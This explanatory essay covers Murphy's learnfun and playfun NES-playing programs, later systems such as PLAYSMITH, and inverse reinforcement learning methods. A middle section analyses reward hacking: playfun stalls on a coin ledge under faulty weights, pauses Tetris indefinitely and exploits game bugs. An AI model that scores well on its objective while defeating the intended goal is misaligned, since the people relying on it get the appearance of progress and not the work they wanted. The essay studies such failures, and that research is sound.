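The program scores an accepted alternative as I(s→n) − I(s→o) + D(o→n). If the old path totals 5, the new path totals 7 and the direct comparison gives 2, the score is 4. If the direct comparison gives −1 instead, the program rejects the alternative even though the new path has the higher total.

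The direct comparison is necessary because the path totals ignore the size of each change. An ordering that rises slightly 100 times and then drops sharply once contributes 99 times its weight, even if it ends lower than it started. Murphy notes that clocks also disadvantage shorter sequences, which makes it harder to cut useless frames.

The program tries each alternative that passed the test with the existing futures and keeps the best. The original stretch is always one of the options, so Murphy considers bad objectives the only risk, apart from the extra computing time. Backtracking didn't help on the coin ledge, even with swapped buttons, because the problem there was the faulty weights.

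Murphy calls the fraction of backtracking alternatives that count as improvements the *improvability* of a state, and a high value may be a sign that play is going badly. Mario tended to be stuck or close to death in states above 30%, while states below 5% tended to be better. Playfun doesn't use this number, but Murphy suggests that it could backtrack further when improvability is high.

### Computing time

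Playfun took about an hour to produce 1,000 frames (16 seconds of play) on a high-end desktop computer. Emulation takes most of that time. If the futures average 425 frames, the midpoint of their range, one round simulates 40 × 40 × 425 = 680,000 frames to choose ten. At 500 microseconds per frame, that would take 340 seconds on one processor, or about 28 seconds if 12 processes shared the work perfectly. The 100 rounds required for 1,000 frames would then take about 47 minutes. This rough estimate leaves out backtracking, which adds work, and caching, which reduces it.

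Caching means storing the result of each emulated step so that the program can look it up if the same input comes up again in exactly the same state. Such repeats are common because many futures begin with the same inputs and because the game ignores some inputs. For example, the game usually ignores the jump button while Mario is in the air, so different presses can lead to identical states. Storing the results makes each new step about 13% slower, but looking up a result is far faster than emulating the step again.

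Murphy ran up to 12 copies of the emulator at once, coordinated by a master program, and got almost 12 times the speed. In his notes from August 2013, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he describes running playfun for many days to get a few minutes of play, and doubts that the single-processor mode still works properly. Bellemare and colleagues' Atari search was similarly slow. It took about 15 seconds to choose each input, or three minutes of computing per second of play, compared with a little over three and a half minutes for playfun.

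### Constants that contain knowledge of the game

Playfun never receives the rules of Super Mario Bros., but Murphy set its constants while watching it play that game. He calls each constant "a scarlet letter of personal shame". The number of futures is mostly a tradeoff between computing time and quality. He finds the limits on the futures' length harder to excuse because they depend on how long events in the game take.

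The upper limit of 800 frames matters most. It has to be longer than the time between Mario's death and his return to the checkpoint, because the orderings show little loss before then. In a game where this took 15 seconds, every future would end too early and a fatal move could look harmless. Even in Super Mario Bros., one of playfun's 50-frame futures can end while Mario is falling into a pit, still moving right, and so count in favour of the move that killed him.

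Murphy could not think of a good way to work out the limit automatically without a recording of the player dying. Such a recording would have helped in other ways too, but would have complicated learnfun's output, which he wanted to keep simple. Swapping the buttons also relies on knowledge from outside the recording, namely that left and right are opposites in most NES games.

### Exact replay and restart

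Playfun depends on being able to play the next few seconds of a game 1,600 times from the same instant and keep the best attempt, whereas a human player can only imagine what might happen next. Replaying from the same instant requires save states and a deterministic game. Ashok and colleagues rely on the same combination to make their Game Boy tests exactly reproducible.

Restarting from a saved state is a large advantage even when the designer supplies the reward. Bellemare and colleagues compared their two search methods, which could save and restore the Atari emulator, with learning programs that could not. At least one of the search methods beat both the best learning program and the best simple baseline on 49 of 55 games.

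Playfun's optimistic score depends on exact replay. If chance affected the game, Mario might cross the pit under future B in the simulation but fall into it in the real run. One good result would then be weak evidence, so the program would need to average over repeated trials. Planning can still work when chance is involved, as it is in half of the 20 games that Gaina and colleagues used. But their programs also need a simulator to test sequences, and many games don't provide one.

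### PLAYSMITH: searching in a model built from recordings

*From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes PLAYSMITH, a system that writes its own simulator of a game in ordinary program code, then searches in that simulator instead of an emulator. A vision-language model, which works with both images and text, builds most of the simulator but takes no part in playing the game.

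PLAYSMITH has three parts. The *Observer* finds objects on the screen and tracks them from frame to frame. The *Predictor* estimates the current situation, including things a single image doesn't show, such as velocities and timers. It also calculates where the objects will be after a given input. The *controller* proposes several input sequences, runs each through the Predictor, plays the first input of the best sequence, and starts again from the next real screen.

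To write the Predictor, the model has to separate what the player causes from what happens anyway. PLAYSMITH pairs every recorded input with how each object moved next, then compares the movements across inputs. The input probably matters if a skier moves left after one key and right after another, but it probably doesn't affect an object that drifts up the screen at the same rate whatever the player presses. Patashu's test for clocks in NES memory makes a similar comparison from a single save state, which gives cleaner evidence. When Tong and colleagues shuffled the input labels, average performance fell by about a third, so the pairing helps.

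PLAYSMITH builds its model by watching a game, but it doesn't infer the goal from a player's behaviour. It receives a written description of the game and, where the benchmark supplies them, the score and a signal that the game has ended. The vision-language model then writes code that scores predicted outcomes. For example, the code rewards overlap with a donut in Little Ski and compares the bird's height with a target height in Flappy Bird. The recordings begin with a "declared cold-start policy", a rule for choosing inputs before the system has built anything, and Tong and colleagues mention no human demonstrator. PLAYSMITH's model of the game therefore replaces playfun's emulator, but the system has no equivalent of learnfun.

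Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, also study games with hidden goals. Their system plays the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives no instructions, and it can't use save states in the real game. It writes a model that must reproduce every move seen so far, then searches that model for reachable states that look like progress, for instance because a colour has disappeared. It treats one of these states as the goal and plays towards it. If reaching that state doesn't end the level, it rules the state out. Twin completed 179 of 183 levels, and its first guess at the goal was right on 156 of those. Skoutnev and colleagues still found inferring the goal harder than building the model, since every move provides evidence about the rules but only finishing a level confirms the goal.

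### PLAYSMITH's results on eight games

Tong and colleagues tested PLAYSMITH on eight browser games, with ten episodes of each. It had six recordings of each game, four for training and two for checking the code. They compared it with an agent that consulted the same vision-language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, before every input. They also tried PLAYSMITH with seven other models, of which GPT-6.1 Sol did best.

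| Game | Random inputs | DeepSeek at every step | PLAYSMITH with DeepSeek | PLAYSMITH with GPT-6.1 Sol | Reference controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome Dino | 58.2 | 61.4 | 101.6 | 231.1 | 239.2 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Doodle Jump | 100.8 | 230.9 | 265.4 | 3,672.8 | 2,584.9 |
| Happy Hop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Asteroids | 440.0 | 580.0 | 2,240.0 | 4,160.0 | 6,020.0 |
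| Fruit Catcher | 30.6 | 219.7 | 315.5 | 122.7 | 267.3 |
| Road Fighter | 165.5 | 196.2 | 256.1 | 304.0 | 467.2 |
| Little Ski | 46.2 | 26.3 | 64.4 | 183.5 | 164.5 |
| Average on a common scale | 0 | 0.103 | 0.299 | 0.706 | 1 |

Scores are scaled so that random inputs get 0 and the reference controller, a fixed program with access to the game's internal state, gets 1. With DeepSeek, PLAYSMITH beat the step-by-step agent on all eight games, but about half of its average score comes from Fruit Catcher. Without that game, the average drops to 0.17. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the reference controller on two games and scored nothing on Happy Hop. The differences between models are uncertain because each score comes from a single attempt at building the system.

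The gain in speed is clearer. PLAYSMITH took 0.29 seconds per step, compared with 4.5 for the step-by-step agent, and used a third as many input tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes), even counting those used for construction. Over ten episodes, construction and play took less time overall than the step-by-step agent, though they took longer on three of the games. Additional episodes need no further calls to the model.

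Search in the Predictor also helped. When Tong and colleagues turned the Predictor off, so that the controller only reacted to the current screen, scores fell on every game. But the Predictor quickly becomes inaccurate. In Flappy Bird, only 44% of simulated runs were still correct after five steps, and in four of the eight games practically none were. Playfun's emulator, by contrast, is exact for all 800 frames of the longest future it simulates.

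How much prediction errors matter depends on where they occur. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that a planner scored 7.5 with either an exact code model or the real environment, while a simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0. The planner scored 0, worse than random inputs, when it relied on a language model's guesses about what would happen next. Some of those failures occurred because the planner couldn't read the language model's replies and treated them as doing nothing.

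A model that passes every check can still fail in play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A code model without this rule matched the real game on every move in a random sample, yet a planner using it won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the correct rules. If a rule shows up in a fraction r of recordings, the chance that N independent recordings all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Six recordings, the number PLAYSMITH had for each game, would all miss a rule that shows up in 2.5% of recordings 86% of the time. Aguilar Martín therefore recommends testing a model on the states the planner visits, or by having it play.

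## Results on seven Nintendo games

Murphy tried learnfun and playfun on seven games in 2013. He tuned the settings on Super Mario Bros. and left them unchanged for the other six. For each of those six, he ran the programs for the first time on one short recording of himself playing. He was working to a deadline for SIGBOVIK, a mostly humorous computer science conference held around 1 April. His paper carries a disclaimer that the work is "100% real" and covers every game he had tried, including the failures.

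| Game | What the program achieved | How far the human recording went | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Finishes World 1-1 every time and 1-2 in each of about three tries, but runs out of lives in 1-3 | Through 1-1 and into 1-2 | Dying costs little under the inferred objective |
| Adventure Island | Beats several levels, then dies in a cave | Not given | Probably the same, since the character also jumps into holes |
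| Pac-Man | Dies on the first level with 13 dots left | Not given | None of the futures reaches the remaining dots |
| The Karate Kid | Reaches the final round of the opening tournament and loses on a tie | The first two of four opponents | The orderings can't express lowering the opponent's health |
| Bubble Bobble | Reaches level 5, where Murphy stopped the run | To the start of level 4 | Increasingly long pauses |
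| Color a Dinosaur | Colours two dinosaurs, apparently at random | Not given | The game has no goal to infer |
| Tetris | Clears no lines and leaves the game paused | Not given, but the first fifth is menus | Placing any piece looks like progress |

The results are anecdotal, with no averages and no comparison against random play or the same search with a hand-written goal. In three games (Super Mario Bros., The Karate Kid and Bubble Bobble), playfun got further than the recording. This at least shows that an inferred objective can guide play in situations the recording doesn't contain. It doesn't show that playfun was the better player, because Murphy recorded only a brief session and couldn't retry from save states.

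The closest thing to a comparison comes from Patashu's thread on TASVideos, where a member named Nach pointed out that an older program, BisqBot, had got several worlds into Super Mario Bros. Patashu replied that BisqBot had to be programmed to treat moving right, power-ups and warp pipes as good and dying as bad. This suggests that a hand-written objective can take a program further in a single game, but the two programs also search differently, and warp pipes skip whole worlds.

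In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the summary of a talk at the Strange Loop programming conference, Murphy writes that the approach works on "dozens of games without modification". Murphy also calls some of the new results impressive and others "hilariously bad", so "works" presumably means that the programs run and do something recognisable.

### Spare lives

*'Playfun' is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games* (Scimeca) describes two of the games in Murphy's follow-up videos. In Gradius, a side-scrolling shooter with a score counter, playfun repeatedly got itself killed when bullets trapped it, but played very well once it was down to one life. It failed badly in The Legend of Zelda, an adventure game where progress is harder to express as a number. The article wrongly says that Murphy defined winning for the program. In *l2p, AI*, a MetaFilter thread that Going To Maine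 (2013) started about the second video, one viewer singled out the name-entry screen as especially funny.

In many games, losing a spare life moves the character back a little and leaves the score unchanged, while losing the last one returns the game to its title screen and clears most of the values the orderings measure. If that happens within the 800 frames of playfun's longest future, the search can detect the loss and avoid it. This explanation is simpler than Scimeca's suggestion that playfun "apparently then understands what's at stake" on its last life.

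In Bubble Bobble, the player's character, Bub, also wasted his early lives and became careful on the last one. Murphy thought that where the character returns quickly after dying, death "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner". In Adventure Island, the character ran into rocks until his health was almost gone and only then began to protect it.

### Moves that exploit the game

Playfun's best moments came from trying inputs that a person would reject as too dangerous. In Pac-Man, it turned straight towards ghosts because it had already simulated the move and found that they would change direction in time. In Adventure Island, the character threw weapons at enemies still off the screen.

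The agent also found bugs. In Super Mario Bros., landing on a Goomba kills it and bounces Mario upwards, while touching an enemy from below normally hurts him. But the game counts any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him. In one jump, Mario bounced off a Goomba towards the feet of another, without enough speed to reach the platform he needed. His jump peaked just before the collision, so he was falling when they touched and got a second bounce, which carried him up to the platform.

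A commenter in Going To Maine's thread said that a very skilled person could make this jump some of the time, but would rarely find it worth the risk. Playfun avoids the risk because it has already tried the jump in the emulator and can repeat the inputs exactly. It also doesn't need to distinguish bugs from intended rules, since it can use anything the game's code allows.

### The coin ledge in World 1-2

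The underground level 1-2 has a tight overhang where enemies emerge just as Mario arrives. Playfun found several ways past them, including waiting, kicking a turtle shell to clear the path, and timing a jump precisely. A ledge just beyond the overhang has four coins and ends at a wall. Coins raise the score, which Murphy believed was part of many of the orderings, and the route below has more enemies. Mario jumped up for the coins and then kept jumping against the wall until time ran out.

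Mario had to turn back to get out, so the search apparently didn't look far enough ahead. The objective also rewarded staying. Besides the clocks, a bug in the game let the screen scroll slightly while Mario made no progress, and these small scrolls counted as gains.

Murphy tried two fixes in turn, an unplanned test of whether the problem lay in the search or the weights. He first had the program search more, with 50 futures instead of 40 and many more backtracking alternatives. After about a thousand hours of processor time, Mario had collected the coins, run out of time, lost all his lives, started again and returned to the same ledge. Murphy then corrected the bug in the weights. Mario still went up for the coins, but he jumped down almost immediately and finished the level.

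The inferred objective is therefore the most likely cause. Ten-frame motifs and futures of up to 800 frames were enough to leave the ledge once the weights were right. Luck could still explain the successes, because some older versions had also got past this spot. But even if the faulty version succeeded half the time, it would succeed three times in a row only one time in eight. Twenty runs with each set of weights, all from the same save state below the ledge, would have settled whether the weights made the difference.

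### The pit in World 1-3

After that success, Mario went on to World 1-3 and immediately jumped into the first pit, which is easy to clear. Murphy believed this really was the best future available. Going back one screen isn't a large loss, the number of lives wasn't part of the objective, and in the other futures Mario was probably struggling with a level that needs a lot of precise jumping.

Lives may be absent because of how learnfun works. A memory location can join an ordering only if its value rises at least once among the snapshots used. The lives counter stays constant if the player neither gains nor loses a life, and it falls if the player dies. It therefore cannot join an ordering when the recording has no extra life, even if the player is competent and cares about lives.

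Playfun's move scoring makes this worse because the optimistic score is never negative, so it subtracts nothing for a death. A fatal move loses only what Mario could have gained by surviving, which isn't much if few of the futures can get through the next stretch.

But the search could also have caused the failure. The shortest futures may end before the death appears in memory. The motifs come from a recording of 1-1 and part of 1-2, so they may rarely combine into the jumps that 1-3 requires.

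Three changes, each made separately from a save state just before the jump, would help to tell these explanations apart:

- *Add the number of lives to the objective, with a large weight.* If Mario stops jumping into the pit, the missing value was the problem.
- *Make every future 800 frames long.* If that is enough, the short futures were hiding the death.
- *Put a human-made sequence that clears the pit among the futures.* If playfun uses it, the objective was adequate and the search had failed to find a good option.

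Murphy reports none of these tests. His own explanation involves both the objective and the search, and more than one of the changes might work.

Pac-Man shows that a program can fail even with a suitable objective. The player's goal is to score points, and Murphy thought a good planner could probably solve the game using the score alone. Playfun ate most of the dots but then wandered so far from the rest that none of the futures it tried reached them. With nothing else to gain, it ran into the ghosts. The longest future lasted thirteen seconds, which should be enough to cross the maze. The input model may therefore matter more than the horizon, because random chunks of button presses seldom add up to a direct route.

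### Pausing in Bubble Bobble

Bubble Bobble requires two presses of Start before play begins. The second press falls within the part of the recording that learnfun uses, so it ends up in a motif. Start pauses the game during play.

On Bub's last life, playfun began to pause whenever the situation looked bad, once for about 1,000 frames. The monsters stood still during a pause, but playfun went on replacing its worst futures. At 12 replacements a round, a pause of that length gives it about 1,200 new or altered futures to try. When one eventually looked good, playfun unpaused the game, followed that future and quickly killed three monsters.

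The input model allowed playfun to pause, and the objective probably rewarded it for doing so, since Murphy notes that values such as the music cursor keep advancing while the game is paused. The horizon seems to have had little effect. To test whether these advancing values are responsible, one could pause the game from a save state, see which orderings rise, remove them from the objective and run the program again. If playfun still pauses, the prospect of a better move later must be enough to make it pause.

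Murphy disliked seeing Start pressed during play but didn't want to simply ban the button. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn, so that it could search for longer without advancing the game. This would also test how useful the pause is. If Bub did equally well with skipped turns and no Start button, the benefit of pausing would have come from the additional searching.

### Pausing in Tetris

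In Tetris, falling pieces stack up, complete rows disappear, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Murphy called playfun's placement of the pieces "worse than random". The program cleared no lines, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game by pressing Start and never resumed.

The menus take up the first fifth of the recording. Learnfun fits ten slices of the recording separately, so roughly two of those slices, and six of the 30 orderings they produce, describe progress through menus. Playfun spent several seconds switching between the menu and the title screen before it started a game.

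Once the program was playing Tetris, each piece it placed earned a few points. Murphy thinks this probably looked like progress and encouraged the program to stack pieces as fast as possible. In *NES-game playing AI*, one commenter gives the same account and adds that the program didn't search far enough ahead to find that completing lines earns even more. Another replies that the program would still have paused just before losing, even if it had searched deeply enough to make lines.

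A deeper search might not have favored clearing lines for the points they earn. Under the scoring rules Murphy describes, an ordering counts as having risen or fallen regardless of the size of the change. If playfun judges futures this way, placing one piece and clearing four lines are equal improvements under an ordering that contains only the score. Clearing lines would stand out only through some other value, such as a count of lines, or because it postpones the end of the game. Murphy saw slightly more sensible play as the screen filled up, probably because some futures then reached the end of the game.

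The second commenter is right that once the stack is nearly at the top, looking further ahead shows only a lost game or rising clocks. But a program that had cleared lines earlier would have reached that position later. The bad stacking and the final pause are therefore separate faults that need separate tests. To test the stacking, one could give playfun longer futures from the first piece, then repeat the run with an objective that rewards cleared lines in proportion to their number. If playfun clears lines only after the second change, the objective caused the bad stacking.

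To find out why pausing scored well in Tetris, one could start just before the game ends and switch off the orderings that rise while it is paused. Removing the Start button would prevent the pause, but it wouldn't explain the score, and the game would end a moment later.

### Reward hacking with an inferred objective

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated or inferred objective without doing what was intended. It can be put more exactly by comparing two policies, π₁ and π₂. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy under the intended reward function and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the one the program uses. A switch from π₁ to π₂ is reward hacking if

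Ĵ(π₂) > Ĵ(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁).

A program is hacking its reward when its own measure goes up while the intended one goes down. The clearest example here is the coin ledge under the faulty weights, where staying put scored higher than finishing the level. Strange behaviour is a poor guide to reward hacking. The pause in Tetris did less damage, because the game was about to end anyway and pausing left the score unchanged. The harm came from how the program had stacked the pieces. In Bubble Bobble, the pause helped Bub to kill monsters, which is what the player wanted. The bounce off the second Goomba was not what the game's programmers intended, but it got Mario further through the level.

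One LessWrong commenter labelled the end of the Tetris run "wireheading", a term for an agent interfering with its own reward signal. The label fits poorly because playfun didn't tamper with the clocks, which would have risen anyway.

Wrongly inferred and wrongly written objectives differ mainly in how people find and repair the mistake. When the Pokémon Red agent paced between two tiles to collect points for moving, its designers could read the rule that rewarded each move and add a penalty for revisiting tiles. Learnfun outputs a long list of weighted orderings over unlabelled bytes, with no explicit rule for staying on the ledge. Murphy also chose not to check which orderings contained the score, so that he wouldn't be tempted to adjust learnfun to a particular game. He could judge the problem only from Mario's behaviour, which led him to work on the search instead of the objective.

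The recording is also a weak check on the orderings learnfun infers from it. Learnfun selects and weights them by how they rise in the recording, so they will look reasonable there. Mistakes show up in situations the player avoided, such as being dead or leaving the game paused.

The remedy depends on the kind of mistake. A recording of the player dying might have shown learnfun's designer what a loss looks like in memory. More recordings would not have helped with The Karate Kid, where the player succeeds by making a number fall. The faulty weights were an ordinary programming error that would have distorted the results from any recording.

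### Two readings on LessWrong

Dr Manhattan, who posted the LessWrong link to Murphy's video, was mainly interested in the bugs as an example of what a really smart AI might look for to win. The commenters in *NES-game playing AI* disagreed about what the programs demonstrate.

One commenter saw Murphy's work as early research on friendly AI, meaning AI that acts in accordance with human values. Learnfun tries to learn from human behaviour which objective to maximise, so Mario's jump into the pit shows a measurable gap between what the program learned and what the player wanted. The commenter compared the work with a well-known thought experiment about an AI that maximises smiling faces, and argued that Murphy had produced a benchmark people could run, along with an imperfect but working solution.

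Another commenter answered that there was nothing friendly about the programs. They were mostly useful for showing how alien a simple maximiser is, and for answering anyone who insists that their own AI would never do something so stupid. The commenter argued that the brilliant and stupid moves have the same source, because finding the Goomba bounce required trying something that looks obviously wrong, like jumping at an enemy. The commenter attributed the bad moves to differences between each game's real goal and the simple objective the program derived.

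That explanation fits the pit fairly well but not Pac-Man, where the score is close to the real goal and the program still lost. Anyone who uses playfun as a warning about mistaken objectives has to distinguish their effects from ordinary search failures, and the videos alone aren't enough to do that.

To serve as a benchmark for whether a program has learned what a person values, the games need an independent measure of those values, and Murphy judged his results by watching them. Such a measure would be easy to build for Super Mario Bros. because the world and level numbers are stored at known memory addresses. An experimenter could hide those numbers from learnfun and check how often the inferred objective gives a higher value to the state that is further along in the game, especially among states that the recording never reached.

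## Inferring a player's aims from the choices made

A player who jumps over a pit could have walked into it. Learnfun ignores such alternatives, which is one reason its objective can omit the number of lives. A method that also accounts for what would have happened without the jump can infer that the player wanted to stay alive.

This comparison also helps with clocks. They advance whatever the player does, so they can't explain why the player chose one input over another.

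Inferring a player's aims from their choices requires information about what else the player could have done and where it would have led. The rules of a board game give every legal move. With an emulator, a program can return to a save state and try other buttons. A program that has only a video must estimate what other inputs would have done.

### Expert moves in board games

Board-game programs used this kind of evidence long before anyone applied it to video games. Such a program typically looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates how good a position is. It is hard to decide how much each feature, such as an extra piece, should count.

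Arthur Samuel, who began writing checkers programs at IBM in the 1950s, took some of his feature weights from published games between masters, a method he called book learning. For each feature, the program counted the legal moves at each position that scored lower than the master's move (L) and higher (H), then calculated (L − H)/(L + H) over many positions. A feature on which 15 alternatives score lower than the master's move and 5 score higher gets 10/20, or 0.5, while one unrelated to good play gets about 0. Features with higher figures deserved more weight.

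The underlying condition is simple. If s\* is the position after the expert's move and s′ is the position after any other legal move, the evaluation function V should satisfy

V(s\*) > V(s′) for every alternative s′.

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used this condition to train neural networks for backgammon. In his *comparison training*, the network receives two positions that an expert could have reached with the same dice roll, and learns to give the higher score to the one the expert chose. It scores each position separately with the same weights, so it can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Tesauro's program Neurogammon learned from 400 games in which he played both sides. It won the backgammon tournament at the first Computer Olympiad in 1989, although it played only as well as an intermediate human.

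The shogi program Bonanza, by Kunihito Hoki, applied the idea on a much larger scale and won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess. No evaluation function can put the expert's move first in every one of tens of thousands of games, so Hoki turned the condition into a penalty and minimised the total:

penalty = Σ σ(V(s′) − V(s\*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. An alternative that scores far below the expert's move adds almost nothing, and one that scores far above it adds almost 1. Because the penalty levels off, a single blunder by the expert can't dominate the fit. Hoki also took the scores from a short search after each move, since a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces can look much better or worse than it is.

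All these methods infer a value rather than a reward. In shogi this hardly matters, because the aim is known to be winning and only the values of the positions along the way are uncertain. In an unfamiliar video game the aim is unknown too, and a value depends on both the aim and the layout of the level. If a player of the small platform game takes the lower branch at tile 4, the fitting condition gives the ground at tile 5 a higher value than the ledge there. If a designer then builds a bridge from the ledge to the flag, that ranking may be wrong, but a reward of 1 for touching the flag is still right, and a program can use it to compute new values.

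Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, also shows how useful a known reward is. He completed it in 1992, keeping Neurogammon's hand-designed features but using reinforcement learning, and it played at the level of the best human tournament players.

### Rewards that explain a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a player's behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Given a player's policy and the rules of the game, the task is to find the reward functions under which no other policy would do better.

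Suppose the game has a finite number of states and each state s has a reward R(s). Let P\* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the player follows their usual policy, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other input a. Ng and Russell proved that the player's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γP\*V, and solving for V gives (I − γP\*)⁻¹R. The condition therefore becomes P\*V ≥ PₐV, which means that the player's input leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other input would. This is the board-game condition again, except that V is no longer free. The program has to calculate it from a reward function and the rules.

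A small maze shows what the condition can and can't establish. A short corridor reaches the exit in 6 steps. A long one takes 10 steps and contains two coins. Let each step cost 1 point and each coin earn c points, and ignore discounting. If the player always takes the long corridor, its total must be at least as high:

2c − 10 ≥ −6, so c ≥ 2.

The choice shows that a coin is worth at least two steps to this player, but sets no upper limit on the coin's value, c. A reward of 0 everywhere also satisfies the condition, because it makes all policies equally good. In a game that never ends, a constant reward for every frame, which is equivalent to rewarding the clock, satisfies it for the same reason.

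Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes as heuristics. One favours rewards that make the player's input much better than the next-best input. The other favours small rewards that are zero in most states. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting problem as

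maximise Σₛ (gap between the player's input and the next best in state s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to the optimality condition and an upper limit on the size of any reward. Here λ sets how strongly the method favours small rewards. Everything is linear once the gaps are written as constraints, so standard linear programming software can solve it quickly. The first preference deals with clocks, since a constant reward creates no gap at all.

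But λ can matter more than the player's behaviour. If we apply the two preferences only to the fork in the maze, with c capped at 10, the gap is 2c − 4 and the penalty is 2λc. For the same choice by the player, the best answer is then c = 10 if λ is below 1, and c = 2, the lowest value the choice allows, if λ is above 1.

The method also needs a lot of information. Komanduru and Honorio study a version of the problem in which the program has to estimate the rules from observed moves. They show that the number of samples that guarantees a correct answer grows roughly as n² log(nk), where n is the number of states and k the number of inputs. That number quadruples if the gap between good and bad inputs halves. With a deterministic emulator, the program doesn't have to estimate the rules, but 2,048 bytes of memory can be in far more states than any program could list.

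### Matching the player's totals

The usual solution is to describe each state by a few features, such as whether the character is on a coin or touching an enemy, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the list of their weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) noticed that, under this assumption, a program can perform as well as the player without knowing the weights.

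They add up each feature over a whole run, with the usual discounting, and average over runs:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π). If the agent's totals μ are within a distance ε of the player's, and the weights w have length at most 1, then the two returns differ by at most ε. The agent can therefore come within ε of the player's return without knowing the weights.

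Their algorithm searches for a policy with matching totals:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the player beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Suppose the player takes the maze's long corridor in 8 runs out of 10, averaging 1.6 coins and 9.2 steps per run. Neither corridor alone gives these averages, since the long one has 2 coins and takes 10 steps, while the short one has no coins and takes 6 steps. Choosing the long corridor with probability 0.8 at the start of each run matches both averages. The algorithm allows such mixtures; otherwise, a person picks an acceptable policy from the collection.

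Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a limited number of rounds, and they calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With 64 features, a discount rate of 0.99 and an allowed error of 10 on a scale where returns can reach 100, their formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. This figure is conservative, and fewer may be enough. If the true reward includes something the features leave out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the omission.

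This may be enough for a program that has to play, but it is a less satisfactory way to find out what the player wanted. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the player's reward function. The weights in step 2 are chosen to best expose the current agent's shortcomings, and they change from round to round. Matching the player's totals also means reproducing the player's mistakes.

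### Treating choices as probabilities

A player who likes coins will sometimes take the short corridor through haste or inattention, but the optimality condition treats every choice as optimal. If the player has taken both corridors, they must be equally good, so c must be 2 whether the player took the long corridor eight times in ten or only once.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that better paths are more likely. If ζ is a complete path through the game, f(ζ) its feature totals and θ the reward weights, then in a deterministic game

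P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Many sets of path probabilities would reproduce the player's average feature totals. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and this formula is called "maximum entropy" because it gives the most even spread that still matches those totals. It adds no preference between paths beyond what the features support.

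Fitting the model means finding the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable. The average log-probability of the recordings is a smooth hill with a single top, and its slope is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ),

the player's average feature totals (f̃) minus the totals that the model currently expects. If the player collects more coins than the model expects, the weight on coins goes up. At the top of the hill the totals match, so the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng carries over.

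The maze is small enough to do by hand. Keep the cost of a step at 1 and let θ be the reward for a coin. The long corridor totals 2θ − 10 and the short one −6, so

P(long) = exp(2θ − 10) / (exp(2θ − 10) + exp(−6)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 2θ)).

The player averages 1.6 coins. Starting from θ = 0 and adding the full slope each time gives:

| Round | Coin reward θ | P(long) | Coins the model expects | Slope |
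|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 0.76 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 0.02 |

In the exact solution, P(long) = 0.8, so 2θ − 4 = ln 4 and θ is about 2.69. A coin is therefore worth roughly 2.7 steps to this player. The inequality showed only that a coin was worth at least 2 steps, and it applied only to a player who never took the short corridor. The extra precision comes from the assumption about how mistakes arise. Fixing the penalty for a step at 1 also fixes how error-prone the player is assumed to be, and a different fixed penalty would give a different value for a coin relative to a step.

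An agent that uses this reward can score higher than the player it learned from. Always taking the long corridor earns 2 × 2.69 − 10 = −4.61 per run, while the player's mixture averages −4.89. The model treats the two short runs as mistakes, so the agent does not repeat them. If the player was bored with coins on those runs, they were not mistakes, and the agent's higher score is not a real improvement.

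A real game has far too many paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end to find the total weight of the paths leaving each state, which gives the probability of each input. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is enough to calculate the slope.

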